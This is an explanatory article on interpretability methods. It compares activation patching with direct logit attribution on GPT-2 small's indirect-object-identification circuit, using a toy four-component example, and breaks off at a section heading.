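# Activation patching and direct logit attribution: what each measures and how they combine in greedy circuit search

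## What is being scored, and on what example?

Activation patching and direct logit attribution are two methods for scoring how much each part of a transformer, the kind of neural network behind most current language models, contributes to a particular behaviour. Activation patching replaces the output of one part and measures how the result changes. Direct logit attribution measures what a part adds directly to the model's output scores. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who try to work out what computation a trained network performs, often use these scores to assemble a circuit, a subset of the network's parts that they claim carries out the behaviour. They often do this greedily, choosing one part at a time by its score.

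### The residual stream

A transformer language model takes a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and produces, at each position, a score for every token that could come next. It first turns each token into a vector that also encodes the token's position. This vector is the starting value of the residual stream, a running sum that passes through every layer of the model. In GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019 and interpretability researchers have studied extensively, the stream is 768 numbers wide. The model has 12 layers, 12 attention heads per layer, and 124 million parameters (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *Same behavior, different mechanism*). Each layer also has one MLP (multilayer perceptron, a small feed-forward network), so the model contains 144 heads and 12 MLPs.

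An attention head moves information between positions. It computes a vector from the stream at the current position and at each earlier one, averages these vectors using attention weights, applies one more linear map, and adds the result to the stream at the current position. An MLP works on one position at a time. Heads and MLPs are the components of the model. Each takes the stream as its input, or "reads" it, and adds a vector back, or "writes" to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues showed in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021) that the heads of a layer run independently and that the layer's output is the sum of theirs, so each head can be treated as a separate component without approximation.

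Let x be the stream that enters a layer. Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, write the layer in two steps:

z = x + h₁(x) + h₂(x) + … + h₁₂(x)

x′ = z + MLP(z)

All 12 heads in a layer read the same x, so none can read another's output. The MLP reads z, which already includes what the heads have added. After all 12 layers, the final stream at any position is the sum of the starting vector, 144 head outputs and 12 MLP outputs, ignoring constant bias terms.

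That sum is exact, but its terms depend on one another. A head in layer 9 computes its output from the residual stream, which contains everything layers 0 to 8 wrote, so a change to an early term also changes later ones. This dependence causes most of the difficulty in scoring components.

### From the stream to a logit difference

After the last layer, the model normalises the stream by subtracting the mean of the 768 entries, dividing by their standard deviation, and applying a learned scale and shift to each entry. (A similar normalisation precedes every attention layer and MLP, and the functions h and MLP above include it.) The model then multiplies the normalised stream by the unembedding matrix, which holds one vector for each token in the vocabulary. The inner product of the normalised stream with a token's vector is the token's logit, or raw score. A softmax converts the logits into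 probabilities.

Suppose the right next word is "Mary" and a tempting wrong one is "John". Write y for the normalised stream at the last position and u for a token's unembedding vector. The logit difference is then

logit(Mary) − logit(John) = y · (u(Mary) − u(John))

The logit difference between the two names therefore depends only on how far y points along a single direction, u(Mary) − u(John), which we can call the output direction. Under softmax, this difference equals the logarithm of the ratio of the two names' probabilities. A difference of 0 means the names are equally likely, and a difference of 3.56 means "Mary" is about 35 times as likely as "John".

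The logit difference improves on the probability of "Mary" alone because it cancels out anything that raises both names' logits equally, such as evidence that some name must come next. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, compared several measures and recommended the logit difference, partly because it detects components that hurt performance, which probability can miss.

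Subtracting the mean and applying the learned scaling treat every term of the stream alike, so after these steps the logit difference would still be a sum with one term for each component. The division makes each component's contribution depend on the others, because the divisor is computed from the entire stream. A component that writes a large vector at right angles to the output direction adds nothing to the logit difference between the names, but it can enlarge the divisor and so shrink every other component's contribution.

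### Indirect object identification

"Mary" and "John" come from the task on which researchers have tested these methods most. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) gave GPT-2 small unfinished sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right next word is "Mary". They called the task indirect object identification (IOI). Mary is the indirect object (IO) and John is the subject (S). S1 and S2 are John's first and second occurrences, and END is the last position, where the model predicts the missing name. The researchers built the prompts from 15 sentence templates, which they filled with names from a list of 100 English first names and with everyday places and objects, each one token long.

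Over 100,000 such prompts, the mean logit difference between IO and S was 3.56. The model preferred IO to S 99.3% of the time and gave IO a mean probability of 49%. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, reports a lower accuracy of 92% for GPT-2 small on its own IOI prompts, but there the model had to generate the name, so IO had to score higher than every other token, not only S.

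A model can solve the task by finding the names, discarding the one that appears twice, and outputting the one that is left. Wang and colleagues traced influence back from the output and found 26 attention heads that they claimed implement this procedure, which they sorted into seven groups. In their notation, head 9.6 is head 6 of layer 9, and both counts start at 0.

| Group | Heads | Job |
|---|---|---|
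| Previous Token | 2.2, 4.11 | Copy information about S to the position just after S1 |
| Duplicate Token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | Attend from S2 to S1 and signal that the name has occurred before |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | Produce the same signal by attending from S2 to the token after S1 |
| S-Inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | Carry the signal to END, where it turns the Name Movers' attention away from S |
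| Name Mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | Attend from END to IO and copy that name to the output |
| Negative Name Mover | 10.7, 11.10 | Write against the name they attend to, which lowers the logit difference |
| Backup Name Mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | Take over name-copying when the Name Movers are out of action |

Some of these labels are more certain than others. Wang and colleagues called 0.10, 5.8 and 5.9 "fuzzy" members of their groups because they also attend to other tokens. They chose the eight backup heads using a threshold on effect size that they admit is arbitrary, and only four of them (9.0, 10.1, 10.6 and 10.10) behave much like Name Movers. Later work has also refined the account of 10.7. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026), which uses the IOI circuit as an outside test of its own method, lists it as a copy-suppression head, which lowers the score of a prompt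 token that earlier layers already favour.

The circuit is still the standard test case. Vaidvanathan et al. describe it as the closest approximation to ground truth in a realistic language model, because people worked it out by hand, group by group, rather than relying on an automatic ranking. But it is ground truth about only one network. He et al. searched for the smallest set of heads that carries the IOI answer in GPT-2 small and in five models of the same architecture that differed only in their random seed. GPT-2 small needed three heads and each of the five needed two, although all six models were at least 98.9% accurate. Under a stricter threshold, some of the five needed two heads and others needed three.

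### Clean and corrupted runs

Scoring a component requires a comparison, usually between a clean prompt that elicits the behaviour and a corrupted prompt that closely matches the clean one but does not call for the same answer. The model's runs on these prompts are called the clean run and the corrupted run. Two kinds of corrupted prompt are common for IOI.

| Prompt | Example | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
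| Clean | When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to | Mary |
| Names swapped | When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to | John |
| Three unrelated names (pABC) | When Alice and Paul went to the store, Susan gave a drink to | None |

Zhang and Nanda make the swapped version by replacing S2 with the indirect object. This gives an ordinary IOI prompt with the roles reversed, so the difference between the logits of "Mary" and "John" turns negative. Wang and colleagues' pABC prompts keep the same grammar but use three random names, none of which repeats, and nothing singles out one of them as the answer.

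The choice between the two determines which components an experiment can detect. A component that responds only to some name occurring twice gives the same output on the clean and swapped prompts, so patching it between them has no effect. Its output does change on a pABC prompt. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, therefore advise making small changes to the prompt to work out what a given component tracks, and changing all the names to find and confirm every component involved. When Vaidvanathan and colleagues ranked all 144 heads by patching with pABC prompts, Induction head 5.5 came second, but with swapped names none of the four Induction heads reached the top 26.

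### What goes in the component's place

To test a component, an experimenter overwrites its output during a run. In zero replacement, the output is replaced with a vector of zeros. Wang and colleagues found the results noisy, probably because zero has no special meaning inside the model and later components may depend on an earlier component's average output as if it were a constant.

Wang and colleagues used mean replacement, which replaces a component's output with its average over a reference set of prompts. Averaging removes the information that varies across the set but keeps what is constant. For example, if a head always outputs some name, its mean still indicates that the output is a name, but not which one. Every IOI prompt repeats a name, so averaging over IOI prompts would have preserved the repetition signal. Wang and colleagues therefore averaged over pABC prompts, separately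 for each sentence template to preserve the grammatical information.

Resample replacement swaps a component's output for the one it produced on one other prompt, usually the corrupted partner. Mueller and colleagues give the main argument for this method, that the component only takes values it would take on some real input, whereas a mean may not be such a value. "Activation patching" strictly means resample replacement, though the term is sometimes used loosely for all of these interventions.

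Whatever the new value is, the patched component keeps it for the rest of the run, and every later component, including the final normalisation, recomputes its output from the altered residual stream. Earlier layers and the other heads in the patched head's layer keep their original outputs, because the patched component's output is not part of their input.

Replacement also lets us define "circuit" precisely. Wang and colleagues treat the model as a graph whose nodes are the terms of its computation and whose edges are the interactions between them. A circuit is a part of this graph, and running it means replacing every node outside it and reading the resulting logits. Their experiments replaced only attention heads and left the MLPs in place, so the 26 heads form a circuit only when the MLPs are intact, which is a substantial condition. Removing any single MLP other than the first did little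 harm, but removing the first reversed the sign of the logit difference, and removing all the later ones together brought it down to −1.1.

### A four-component example

With 156 components that each write vectors of 768 numbers, the effect of a replacement is impractical to follow by hand. A model with four components that each output a single number is small enough to follow and keeps the features that matter. D detects a repeated name. N is a name mover that reads D. B is a backup that reads both D and N. P favours the right name based only on the prompt, and no other component reads P.

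| Component | Rule | Clean run | Corrupted run |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | d = 1 if a name repeats, otherwise 0 | 1 | 0 |
| N | n = 2d | 2 | 0 |
| B | b = d(1.5 − 0.75n) | 0 | 0 |
| P | p, set by the prompt | 0.6 | 0 |
| Logit difference | Y = n + b + p | 2.6 | 0 |

The corrupted prompt is of the pABC kind. It has no repeated name and gives no reason to prefer "Mary" to "John", so its logit difference is 0. The numbers n, b and p are amounts written along the output direction, measured in logits, with the normalisation scale fixed at 1. D writes nothing along that direction. It writes to a part of the stream that only N and B read, so d affects Y only through n and b and does not appear in the formula for Y.

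When a name repeats, d is 1 and B's rule becomes b = 1.5 − 0.75n. In the clean run N writes its normal 2, so B writes 0. B's output rises by 0.75 for each unit that N's output falls below 2, reaching 1.5 when N writes nothing. When no name repeats, d is 0 and B writes nothing, whatever N does. B therefore writes nothing in either ordinary run, and only an intervention can change that.

Every component writes 0 in the corrupted run, so zero replacement, resample replacement and a mean over corrupted prompts all insert the same value here. If the experimenter holds N at 0 in the clean run, D stays at 1 because it comes before N, P stays at 0.6 because it does not read N, and B recomputes to 1 × (1.5 − 0.75 × 0) = 1.5. If the experimenter holds D at 0 instead, N recomputes to 0, and B is also 0 because it now reads d = 0.

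## What does direct logit attribution measure?

Direct logit attribution (DLA) measures how much of the logit difference comes from what a component itself writes into the final residual stream. A single run of the model, with no activations replaced, gives scores for all 156 components of GPT-2 small.

### Deriving the score

Let r be the residual stream at END after the last layer. It is a sum:

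r = e + c₁ + c₂ + … + c₁₅₆

Here e is the starting vector and each c is what one head or MLP wrote at END. Outputs at other positions do not appear, because the model predicts the missing name from END alone. If a head writes something useful at S2, a later head has to move it to END, and DLA counts only the later head's output.

In symbols, the final normalisation is

y = g ⊙ (r − mean(r)) / s + k

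Here ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication, g and k are the learned scale and shift, and s is the standard deviation of r's entries. Each component's term depends on the other components only through s.

DLA deals with this by freezing s. The experimenter records its value during the run and from then on treats it as a fixed number, the same for every component. The dot product with the output direction then gives each component's score:

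DLA(c) = [g ⊙ (c − mean(c)) / s] · (u(Mary) − u(John))

The scores add up to the logit difference:

logit(Mary) − logit(John) = DLA(e) + DLA(c₁) + … + DLA(c₁₅₆) + bias terms

One bias term comes from the shift k and is the same on every prompt about these two names. The others come from a constant vector that each attention layer adds, which belongs to no particular head. The equation is exact because s is frozen at the value the model divided by in that run. Freezing s causes an error only when someone treats a component's score as the effect of removing that component.

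In the four-component example, each component's score is its clean output. N scores 2.0, P scores 0.6, and D and B both score 0. The scores sum to 2.6, the clean logit difference.

Some tasks have no obvious wrong answer like "John" whose logit can be subtracted from the correct answer's. *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (2023), which examines how DeepMind's Chinchilla model answers multiple-choice questions, suggests subtracting the mean logit instead, either over the whole vocabulary or over the possible answers.

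An exact sum can still contain large terms of opposite sign. In *Through the Looking Glass*, Oskin (2026) scored individual MLP neurons and attention-head channels in a model with GPT-2 small's architecture. For the median prediction, the contributions against the predicted token came to 20 times the net total. The 53 highest-scoring pieces reached 90% of the net total, but it took 23,971 pieces to reach 90% of the sum of absolute contributions. A head or MLP adds up many such pieces, so some of this cancellation happens inside components and doesn't show in their scores. Percentages can still mislead, because a component "responsible for half the logit difference" has a score half as large as the net total after cancellation, and several components can each be responsible for more than 100%.

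### Splitting a head's score by source token

A head's output at END is a weighted sum over the positions it attends to. Let αⱼ be the attention weight on position j, and vⱼ the vector the head takes from that position, after the head's own linear maps. With s frozen, the score splits in the same way as the output:

DLA(c) = α₁ DLA(v₁) + α₂ DLA(v₂) + …

For a Name Mover, the split shows how much of the score comes from the position of "Mary" and how much from other positions. The term "source token" is slightly imprecise, because by layer 9 the residual stream at "Mary" also holds information that earlier heads moved there from other words.

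The split separates what a head attends to from what it writes. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (Gema, Alex and Minervini, 2026) gives an example in which the answer to a question is "Yuki" and the relevant words in the text are "Eiffel Tower". One head puts an attention weight of 0.30 on those words but writes almost nothing towards "Yuki", while another puts only 0.08 on them and contributes 1.3 towards the answer.

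One study used direct logit attribution scores to find attention heads that retrieve an answer from a long text when the question and the relevant passage share no wording. Each head's score was its contribution to the logits from the relevant passage minus its contribution from a stretch of the same length elsewhere. In Qwen3-8B, disabling the 50 heads with the highest scores lowered ROUGE-L, a measure of overlap with the reference answer that runs from 0 to 1, from 0.401 to 0.000. Disabling the top 50 heads ranked by attention weight alone lowered it only to 0.148. Across six models, disabling heads by logit score did more damage than disabling them by attention weight in three and about the same in two. In the sixth, Gemma-3-27B, the attention ranking did more damage when 20 or more heads were disabled. A head's contribution to the logits is therefore useful evidence about its role, though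 it did not give the better ranking in every model.

In *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time*, Zeng, Lee and colleagues (2026) used the split on prompts where a user's instruction conflicts with the system's. For each head, they added up the contributions from each instruction separately. In the heads that favoured the user's instruction, they strengthened the vectors from the system instruction and weakened those from the user's. On one set of prompts, this raised the rate at which Llama-3.1-8B followed the system instruction from 6.8% to 83.5%.

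Both papers leave the final normalisation out of their formulas. Dropping s multiplies every score at a given position by the same factor, so it does not change the ranking of heads on a single prompt. But the scores are no longer in logits, and prompts with a larger final stream get more weight in an average.

### Plain and contrast scores

The score defined above, which we call the plain score, uses only the clean run. It includes whatever a component writes on every prompt, whether or not it is relevant to the task. Suppose an MLP always slightly raises the logit for "Mary" relative to "John", perhaps because "Mary" was more common in the training text. Its plain score on the example prompt is positive, even though the MLP did not help determine who received the drink. Averaging over many prompts with random names removes this particular bias, because each name is then the wrong answer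 as often as the right one.

The contrast score subtracts what the component writes on the corrupted prompt:

contrast(c) = DLA(c in the clean run) − DLA(c in the corrupted run)

Both terms use the clean run's s. In the four-component example, every component writes 0 in the corrupted run, so the plain and contrast scores are equal. If P wrote 0.4 in the corrupted run, its plain score would still be 0.6, but its contrast score would be 0.2.

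The contrast score should be compared with activation patching from a corrupted prompt, because both are based on the same change in the component's output. The plain score corresponds to zero replacement. Researchers who compare a plain score with the effect of resample replacement will find differences unrelated to how components interact.

Contrast scores add up exactly to the gap between the clean and corrupted logit differences only if both runs have the same scale s. Otherwise, the corrupted logit difference enters the sum multiplied by the ratio of the two scales. This hardly matters with pABC prompts, because their corrupted logit difference should average close to 0. With swapped names, the corrupted logit difference is large and negative, so a 5% difference in scale shifts the sum by 5% of that large value.

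### What the score leaves out

Wendler (2024), in *Direct logit attribution*, sets out the limits of the method in one line of algebra. Let a be a head's output, R(a) what the rest of the computation adds afterwards, and U the unembedding. Leaving out the normalisation,

logits = U(a + R(a)) = U a + U R(a)

DLA computes the first term. It holds *R(a)* fixed at its value from the run, but removing *a* would change the input to the later components and therefore change *R*.

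The four-component example shows two ways this can matter. D scores 0, although N writes nothing without D. N scores 2.0, although B would write 1.5 if N wrote nothing. Both scores correctly measure what the component wrote to the output in the clean run, but they don't predict what the model would do without that component.

MLP 8 in GPT-2 small is a real counterpart to D. In *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023) gave the model prompts like "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", where it favours two-digit endings above 32. When they multiplied MLP 8's output by the unembedding, they saw no preference for later years. But corrupting MLP 8's routes through later MLPs cut performance by 39%, compared with 14% for its direct route to the output.

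Oskin tested whether the scores predict the effect of removing several components at once by summing the scores of the top components and then removing them. The predicted token's logit fell by 42% of the sum when 4 components were removed, 50% for 16 and 47% for 64. Oskin attributes the shortfall to self-repair, in which the remaining components partly compensate for the removed ones.

Direct and total effects can also rank components differently. *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* reports that the total effects of 45 high-scoring components in Chinchilla followed their direct effects "only somewhat", and that the top two had much smaller total effects. Gema and colleagues compared their ten highest-scoring heads with the ten that activation patching ranked highest. The two lists shared two heads in Qwen3-8B and three in Gemma-3-12B. They therefore claim that their top-scoring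 heads matter as a set, not that each head is essential.

*Explaining the Explainer* (2026), which looks for circuits in transformers that fit formulas to data, plots the change in a logit when the researchers patch individual heads and calls it "direct logit attribution". This report calls that activation patching. The paper's finding that "direct logit attribution" gives circuits with far more components than necessary is therefore not evidence against the score derived above.

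### How close is the score to the true direct effect?

Removing a component would not change the logit difference by exactly its DLA score, even if the outputs of later components were held fixed, because DLA keeps the original normalisation scale s. To find the true direct effect, we subtract c from the final stream r, recompute the normalisation with a new scale s′, and compare the resulting logit difference with the original.

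A component's DLA can differ from its true direct effect, as an example with a two-number stream shows. Suppose the output is the first number after normalisation, which divides the stream by its length. Component A writes (3, 0) and component B writes (0, 4), so the stream is (3, 4), its length is 5 and the output is 3/5 = 0.6. DLA gives A 0.6 and B 0. Without B, the stream is (3, 0), its length is 3 and the output rises to 1. B's true direct effect is therefore 0.6 − 1 = −0.4, because B increases the length by which the stream is divided.

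The same reasoning gives a general formula. Let L be the sum of all the scores, which is the logit difference without the shift's constant. Removing c leaves L − DLA(c), and the new scale multiplies that by s/s′. So

direct effect(c) = DLA(c) − (s/s′ − 1) × (L − DLA(c))

The gap is large when c changes the scale a lot and when much of the measured quantity comes from other components.

*Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (Baroni, Schaeffer et al., 2025) measured the gap between DLA and the direct effect for every attention head in GPT-2 small, using the logit of the correct next token on 1,000 sequences of 512 tokens. The average absolute gap was 49% of the average size of the direct effect (95% confidence interval: 30 to 66%).

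They repeated the measurement on a version of the model with a constant scale. To make it, they replaced s with a constant in one normalisation step at a time, training the model further between replacements so that it could adapt. The modified model predicted text slightly worse, with a loss of 2.88 against 2.79 on one test set, and its DLA error was 0%. A control model with the same amount of extra training but unchanged normalisation had an error of 58%, so the extra training does not explain the improvement. The 0% follows from the algebra, because s′ always equals s when the scale is constant. The 49% error in the original model is more informative, because it shows that the gap can be large in the model researchers actually study.

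It probably overstates the error for a logit difference, though. Suppose a component writes nothing along the directions of two tokens whose logits are 40 and 37, but removing it lowers s by 2%. The logits rise to about 40.8 and 37.8. The component's direct effect is therefore −0.8 on the first token's logit but only −0.06 on the difference between the two logits, and DLA gives 0 for both. Oskin found a related problem when removing components from the released GPT-2. The ratio of the actual effect to the predicted effect was negative when measured on the predicted token's raw logit, and Oskin recommends measuring the token's margin over its strongest competitor instead.

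Hanna and colleagues had earlier run a milder check on the greater-than task. For the three most important neurons of MLP 10, they compared two heatmaps of which years each neuron favoured. They made the first by multiplying the neuron's output by the unembedding, without normalisation. For the second they used path patching, which lets a change travel only along chosen routes, here straight from the neuron to the output. They replaced each neuron's output with its value on a prompt whose starting year ended in 01. The two heatmaps had essentially the same pattern and differed only in magnitude. The same was true of the top ten neurons, whether the researchers summed their separate effects or patched them together.

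These results are compatible. A single neuron contributes so little to the stream that it barely changes s, whereas a whole head can change it more. Hanna and colleagues also compared patterns across years, so a common factor did not affect their comparison, while Baroni and colleagues counted every discrepancy in size as error. The two studies suggest that DLA is fairly reliable for identifying which tokens a component favours, but less reliable for measuring the size of its direct effect. A single correction factor would not fix this, because Baroni and colleagues found no consistent proportion between the error and the size of the effect.

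When the size of a component's direct effect matters, the experimenter can calculate the true effect with little compute. They subtract the component's output from the stored final residual stream and repeat only the last normalisation and the unembedding. However, these effects no longer add up exactly to the logit difference.

### Clean-up behaviour

A correct direct effect can still mislead if later components erase what an earlier one wrote. Dao, Lau and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, found this in gelu-4l, a four-layer transformer. Head 0.2 writes a vector into the residual stream in layer 0, later components use it, and heads in layer 2 then write roughly its negative. The researchers call this clean-up and suggest that it serves to free space in the stream.

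They tracked how much of the vector written by head 0.2 remained in the residual stream, from 1 (all of it) to 0 (none). Over 300 prompts from the model's training data, the median was about 1 from layer 0 until the end of layer 1, and fell to about 0 after the attention heads of layer 2. The median combined output of heads 2.2 to 2.7 along the vector was −0.903, so these six heads removed about 90% of what head 0.2 had written.

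To test whether these heads were responding to head 0.2, Dao and colleagues subtracted head 0.2's output from the values that the layer-2 heads copy and left every other component's input unchanged. The six heads then largely stopped writing against that output, and much more of it stayed in the residual stream. The erasure therefore depends on head 0.2's output and is not a fixed vector that happens to point the other way.

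To show the effect on DLA, Dao and colleagues deliberately chose four prompts on which head 0.2 had a sizeable score. One was "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the", where the model's logit for "bottom" was 1.07 higher than its logit for "top". They then gave the head unrelated text of the same length as input, 300 times for each prompt. Its score hardly changed, while the scores of the other heads that ranked highest on these prompts changed sharply. They concluded that head 0.2 was not really helping to choose the word. It seems to carry information about position, and its vector happens to line up with the difference between the chosen tokens.

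The erasing heads receive scores of the opposite sign. If a head writes 1.0 along the output direction and later heads write −0.9 to remove it, DLA gives the first head a large positive score and the later heads a large negative total, although together they contribute only 0.1. Dao and colleagues looked for this pattern at about 30,000 positions in 30 training texts, using the logit difference between the model's top two predictions. Head 0.2's score correlated only weakly with the summed scores of the six heads, at −0.159. They thought the six heads' other functions might be hiding the relation. When they isolated the part of the six heads' output that came from copying head 0.2's vector, the correlation was −0.716.

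This problem is separate from the frozen scale. If an experimenter subtracts head 0.2's vector from the final stream and leaves the erasing heads' output in place, the logit difference changes by roughly the head's score. Removing the normalisation, as Baroni and colleagues did, would therefore not help. The contrast score would help here, because head 0.2 writes almost the same vector whatever the text, and the score's subtraction would cancel it. It would not help when later heads erase a vector that depends on the prompt.

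The evidence comes from one head in a small model and four prompts picked to make the problem visible, so it does not show how common clean-up is. Dao and colleagues suggest re-examining early heads with high DLA scores in other models. The earlier a component is, the more components after it could erase its output. Only the final normalisation follows the last MLP, so no later component can clean up what that MLP writes.

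## What does activation patching measure?

An activation patching score includes both a component's direct effect on the output and its indirect effect through later components. Direct logit attribution measures only the direct effect. However, activation patching requires a new run of the model for each component.

### The procedure

For a pair of IOI prompts, the experiment goes as follows.

1. Run the model on the clean prompt, store (or "cache") every component's output, and record the logit difference between "Mary" and "John".
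2. Do the same on the corrupted prompt, with the same two names in the logit difference.
3. Pick a component and a direction. In noising, rerun the clean prompt and overwrite the component's output with its stored corrupted value. In denoising, rerun the corrupted prompt and overwrite the output with its stored clean value.
4. Let the later components recompute, and read the new logit difference.
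5. Subtract. The noising effect is the clean logit difference minus the patched one. The denoising effect is the patched logit difference minus the corrupted one. A component that helps has a positive effect in either case.
6. To get a fraction instead of logits, divide by the gap between the clean and corrupted logit differences.
7. Repeat for the other components and average over many prompt pairs.

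"Patching effect" without further qualification will mean the noising effect.

After step 6, a value of 1 means the patch moved the result all the way from one run's value to the other's, and 0 means it did nothing. Zhang and Nanda always normalise the logit difference this way. But the fraction depends on the corrupted prompt. With pABC prompts, the gap between the two runs is roughly the clean logit difference, about 3.56 for GPT-2 small. With swapped names, the corrupted value is about as far below zero as the clean one is above it, so the gap is about twice as large and an effect of 1 logit gives about half the fraction.

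Steps 3 to 5 take one forward pass for each component and each prompt pair. Patching all 156 components of GPT-2 small on 1,000 pairs takes 156,000 patched runs per direction, which is feasible for a model of that size. The compute required grows quickly as models get larger and the patched parts get smaller. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, counted 2.7 billion neurons to patch in the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla on a single 1,024-token prompt, with each neuron counted separately at each position.

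An experimenter can patch a head at all positions or at one position at a time. Patching by position shows where in the sentence the information is. In an IOI example from *Attribution Patching*, Nanda patches the whole residual stream at one layer and position, using swapped names and denoising. In the early layers, only patching the stream at S2 restores the right answer. Around layers 7 and 8, the effect moves to END, where the S-Inhibition heads act. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend starting with coarse patches like these before patching single heads.

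### Both directions on the four-component example

In the example, the clean run ends at Y = 2.6 and the corrupted run at Y = 0. The table gives n + b + p after each patch.

| Patched component | Noised run | Noising effect | Denoised run | Denoising effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 0 + 0 + 0.6 = 0.6 | 2.0 | 2 + 0 + 0 = 2.0 | 2.0 |
| N | 0 + 1.5 + 0.6 = 2.1 | 0.5 | 2 + 0 + 0 = 2.0 | 2.0 |
| B | 2 + 0 + 0.6 = 2.6 | 0 | 0 + 0 + 0 = 0 | 0 |
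| P | 2 + 0 + 0 = 2.0 | 0.6 | 0 + 0 + 0.6 = 0.6 | 0.6 |

D had a DLA score of 0, but its patching effect is 2.0 in both directions, because N's output depends on D's.

Noising and denoising give different results for N. Noising N removes the 2.0 it writes, but B makes up 1.5 of that, so the output falls by only 0.5. Denoising N inserts its clean value of 2.0 while d is still 0, so B writes nothing and the output rises by the full 2.0.

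B's clean and corrupted outputs are the same, so it scores 0 both ways, regardless of how important it is once N is removed. In this example, the only sign that B exists is the gap between N's two scores.

Patching effects also don't have to add up to the difference between the two prompts. In the table, the noising effects sum to 3.1 and the denoising effects to 4.6, while the difference is only 2.6.

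### Necessity and sufficiency

Heimersheim and Nanda describe noising as a test of whether a component's clean output is necessary to maintain the behaviour, and denoising as a test of whether it is sufficient to restore it. The terms "necessary" and "sufficient" fit all-or-nothing behaviour best. When the behaviour is measured by a logit difference, both are matters of degree. Without N's clean output, the model loses 0.5 of its logit difference of 2.6, and that output alone brings back 2.0.

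Logic gates illustrate why denoising and noising can give different results. Suppose component C is active only if both A and B are (an AND gate). Denoising A alone does nothing, because B still has its corrupted value, and denoising B alone fails for the same reason. Only denoising C restores the output. Noising any one of the three breaks the behaviour, so noising finds the whole circuit in one pass. Now suppose C is active if either A or B is (an OR gate). Noising A alone does nothing, because B is still clean, but denoising either A or B restores the output, so in this case denoising finds the whole circuit.

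N and B in the example are close to an OR gate, since either can raise the logit difference once D has detected a repeated name. Heimersheim and Nanda associate AND gates in real transformers with serial dependence, such as a later head that depends on an earlier one, and OR gates with parallel redundancy, such as backup heads.

The order of the layers creates another asymmetry between noising and denoising, which they illustrate with a made-up circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head in layer 0 copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in layer 1 turns the combination into a higher logit for "Prize". Noising shows that the head, the neuron and both words' embeddings matter, while denoising finds only the neuron. The neuron's stored clean output was computed from clean inputs, so inserting it restores the answer even though the head's output in the patched run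 is still corrupted. A successful denoising patch therefore only needs to cover a cross-section of the circuit, and its success is little evidence of which earlier components produced the restored values.

Researchers disagree about which direction deserves more weight. Nanda considers evidence that a component is sufficient much stronger than evidence that it matters. Vaidvanathan and colleagues say that noising is nevertheless the default for ranking components. Their 2026 analysis makes the difference between the directions measurable.

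### The interaction term

Write Y(x, m) for the logit difference when the model runs on prompt x while one component's output is held at its value from prompt m. Each component then has four runs, two of them unpatched and shared by all components:

noising effect = Y(clean, clean) − Y(clean, corrupted)

denoising effect = Y(corrupted, clean) − Y(corrupted, corrupted)

interaction = Y(clean, clean) − Y(corrupted, clean) − Y(clean, corrupted) + Y(corrupted, corrupted)

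The third line is the first minus the second, so

noising effect = denoising effect + interaction

For N, the four values are 2.6, 2.0, 2.1 and 0. The interaction is 2.6 − 2.0 − 2.1 + 0 = −1.5, and the noising effect is 2.0 − 1.5 = 0.5, as in the table. The interactions of D, B and P are all 0.

The equation follows from arithmetic, so it holds for any model and any measure. Vaidvanathan and colleagues interpret it using causal mediation analysis, a branch of statistics for measuring how much of a cause's effect passes through a given intermediate variable. A component's bypass is everything that reaches the later layers without passing through that component. For a head, the bypass consists of the residual stream from earlier layers and the other heads in its own layer. Denoising changes the component's output while the bypass keeps its corrupted value, and statisticians call the result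 the pure indirect effect. The interaction is the part of the noising effect that arises only when the component and its bypass both carry clean values.

The term "natural indirect effect" can confuse readers who move between fields. Judea Pearl introduced it in 2001 for the quantity that Vaidvanathan and colleagues call pure, but they use it for the noising effect.

Which effect counts as "pure" also depends on the choice of baseline, because exchanging the labels "clean" and "corrupted" turns each direction into the other, apart from the sign. The algebra therefore doesn't support the idea that denoising gives the component's real contribution and noising contaminates it. Vaidvanathan and colleagues themselves advise against trying to eliminate the interaction and treat it as information about how the model works.

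They also show what determines its size:

interaction = δ_Mᵀ H̄ δ_B

Here δ_M is the change in the component's output between the two prompts, and δ_B is the change in its bypass. H̄ is the Hessian (the matrix of second derivatives) of the logit difference with respect to the residual stream that the component writes to, averaged over the parallelogram whose corners are the values of that stream in the four runs. The formula measures how much the effect of the component's change on the logit difference depends on whether the bypass has changed too.

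N makes this concrete. Once N has written its output, the rest of the model computes

Y = n + d(1.5 − 0.75n) + p

The slope of Y in n is 1 − 0.75d, so it falls by 0.75 for each unit of d. The only second derivative involved is therefore −0.75 everywhere, and no averaging is necessary. Between the two prompts, n changes by 2 and d by 1, which gives 2 × (−0.75) × 1 = −1.5.

The formula also gives an upper limit on the interaction, which is the length of δ_M times the length of δ_B times the greatest curvature anywhere on the parallelogram. The interaction is therefore small when the two prompts are very similar. It can be large when they are very different, but it need not be, because it is 0 at any distance if the later layers just add the two changes together. When Vaidvanathan and colleagues moved six IOI heads step by step from their clean to their corrupted outputs, the interaction grew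 roughly in proportion to the distance.

Simple addition is common in models built with Tracr, a compiler that turns short programs into transformer weights. Researchers test methods on these models, whose correct circuits are known in advance. In 99 of 129 Tracr programs from one benchmark, the interaction was below 0.00001 for every component and every input pair. Finding circuits reliably in those models is therefore weak evidence that a method can handle the interactions in GPT-2.

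### Which heads rank low in each direction

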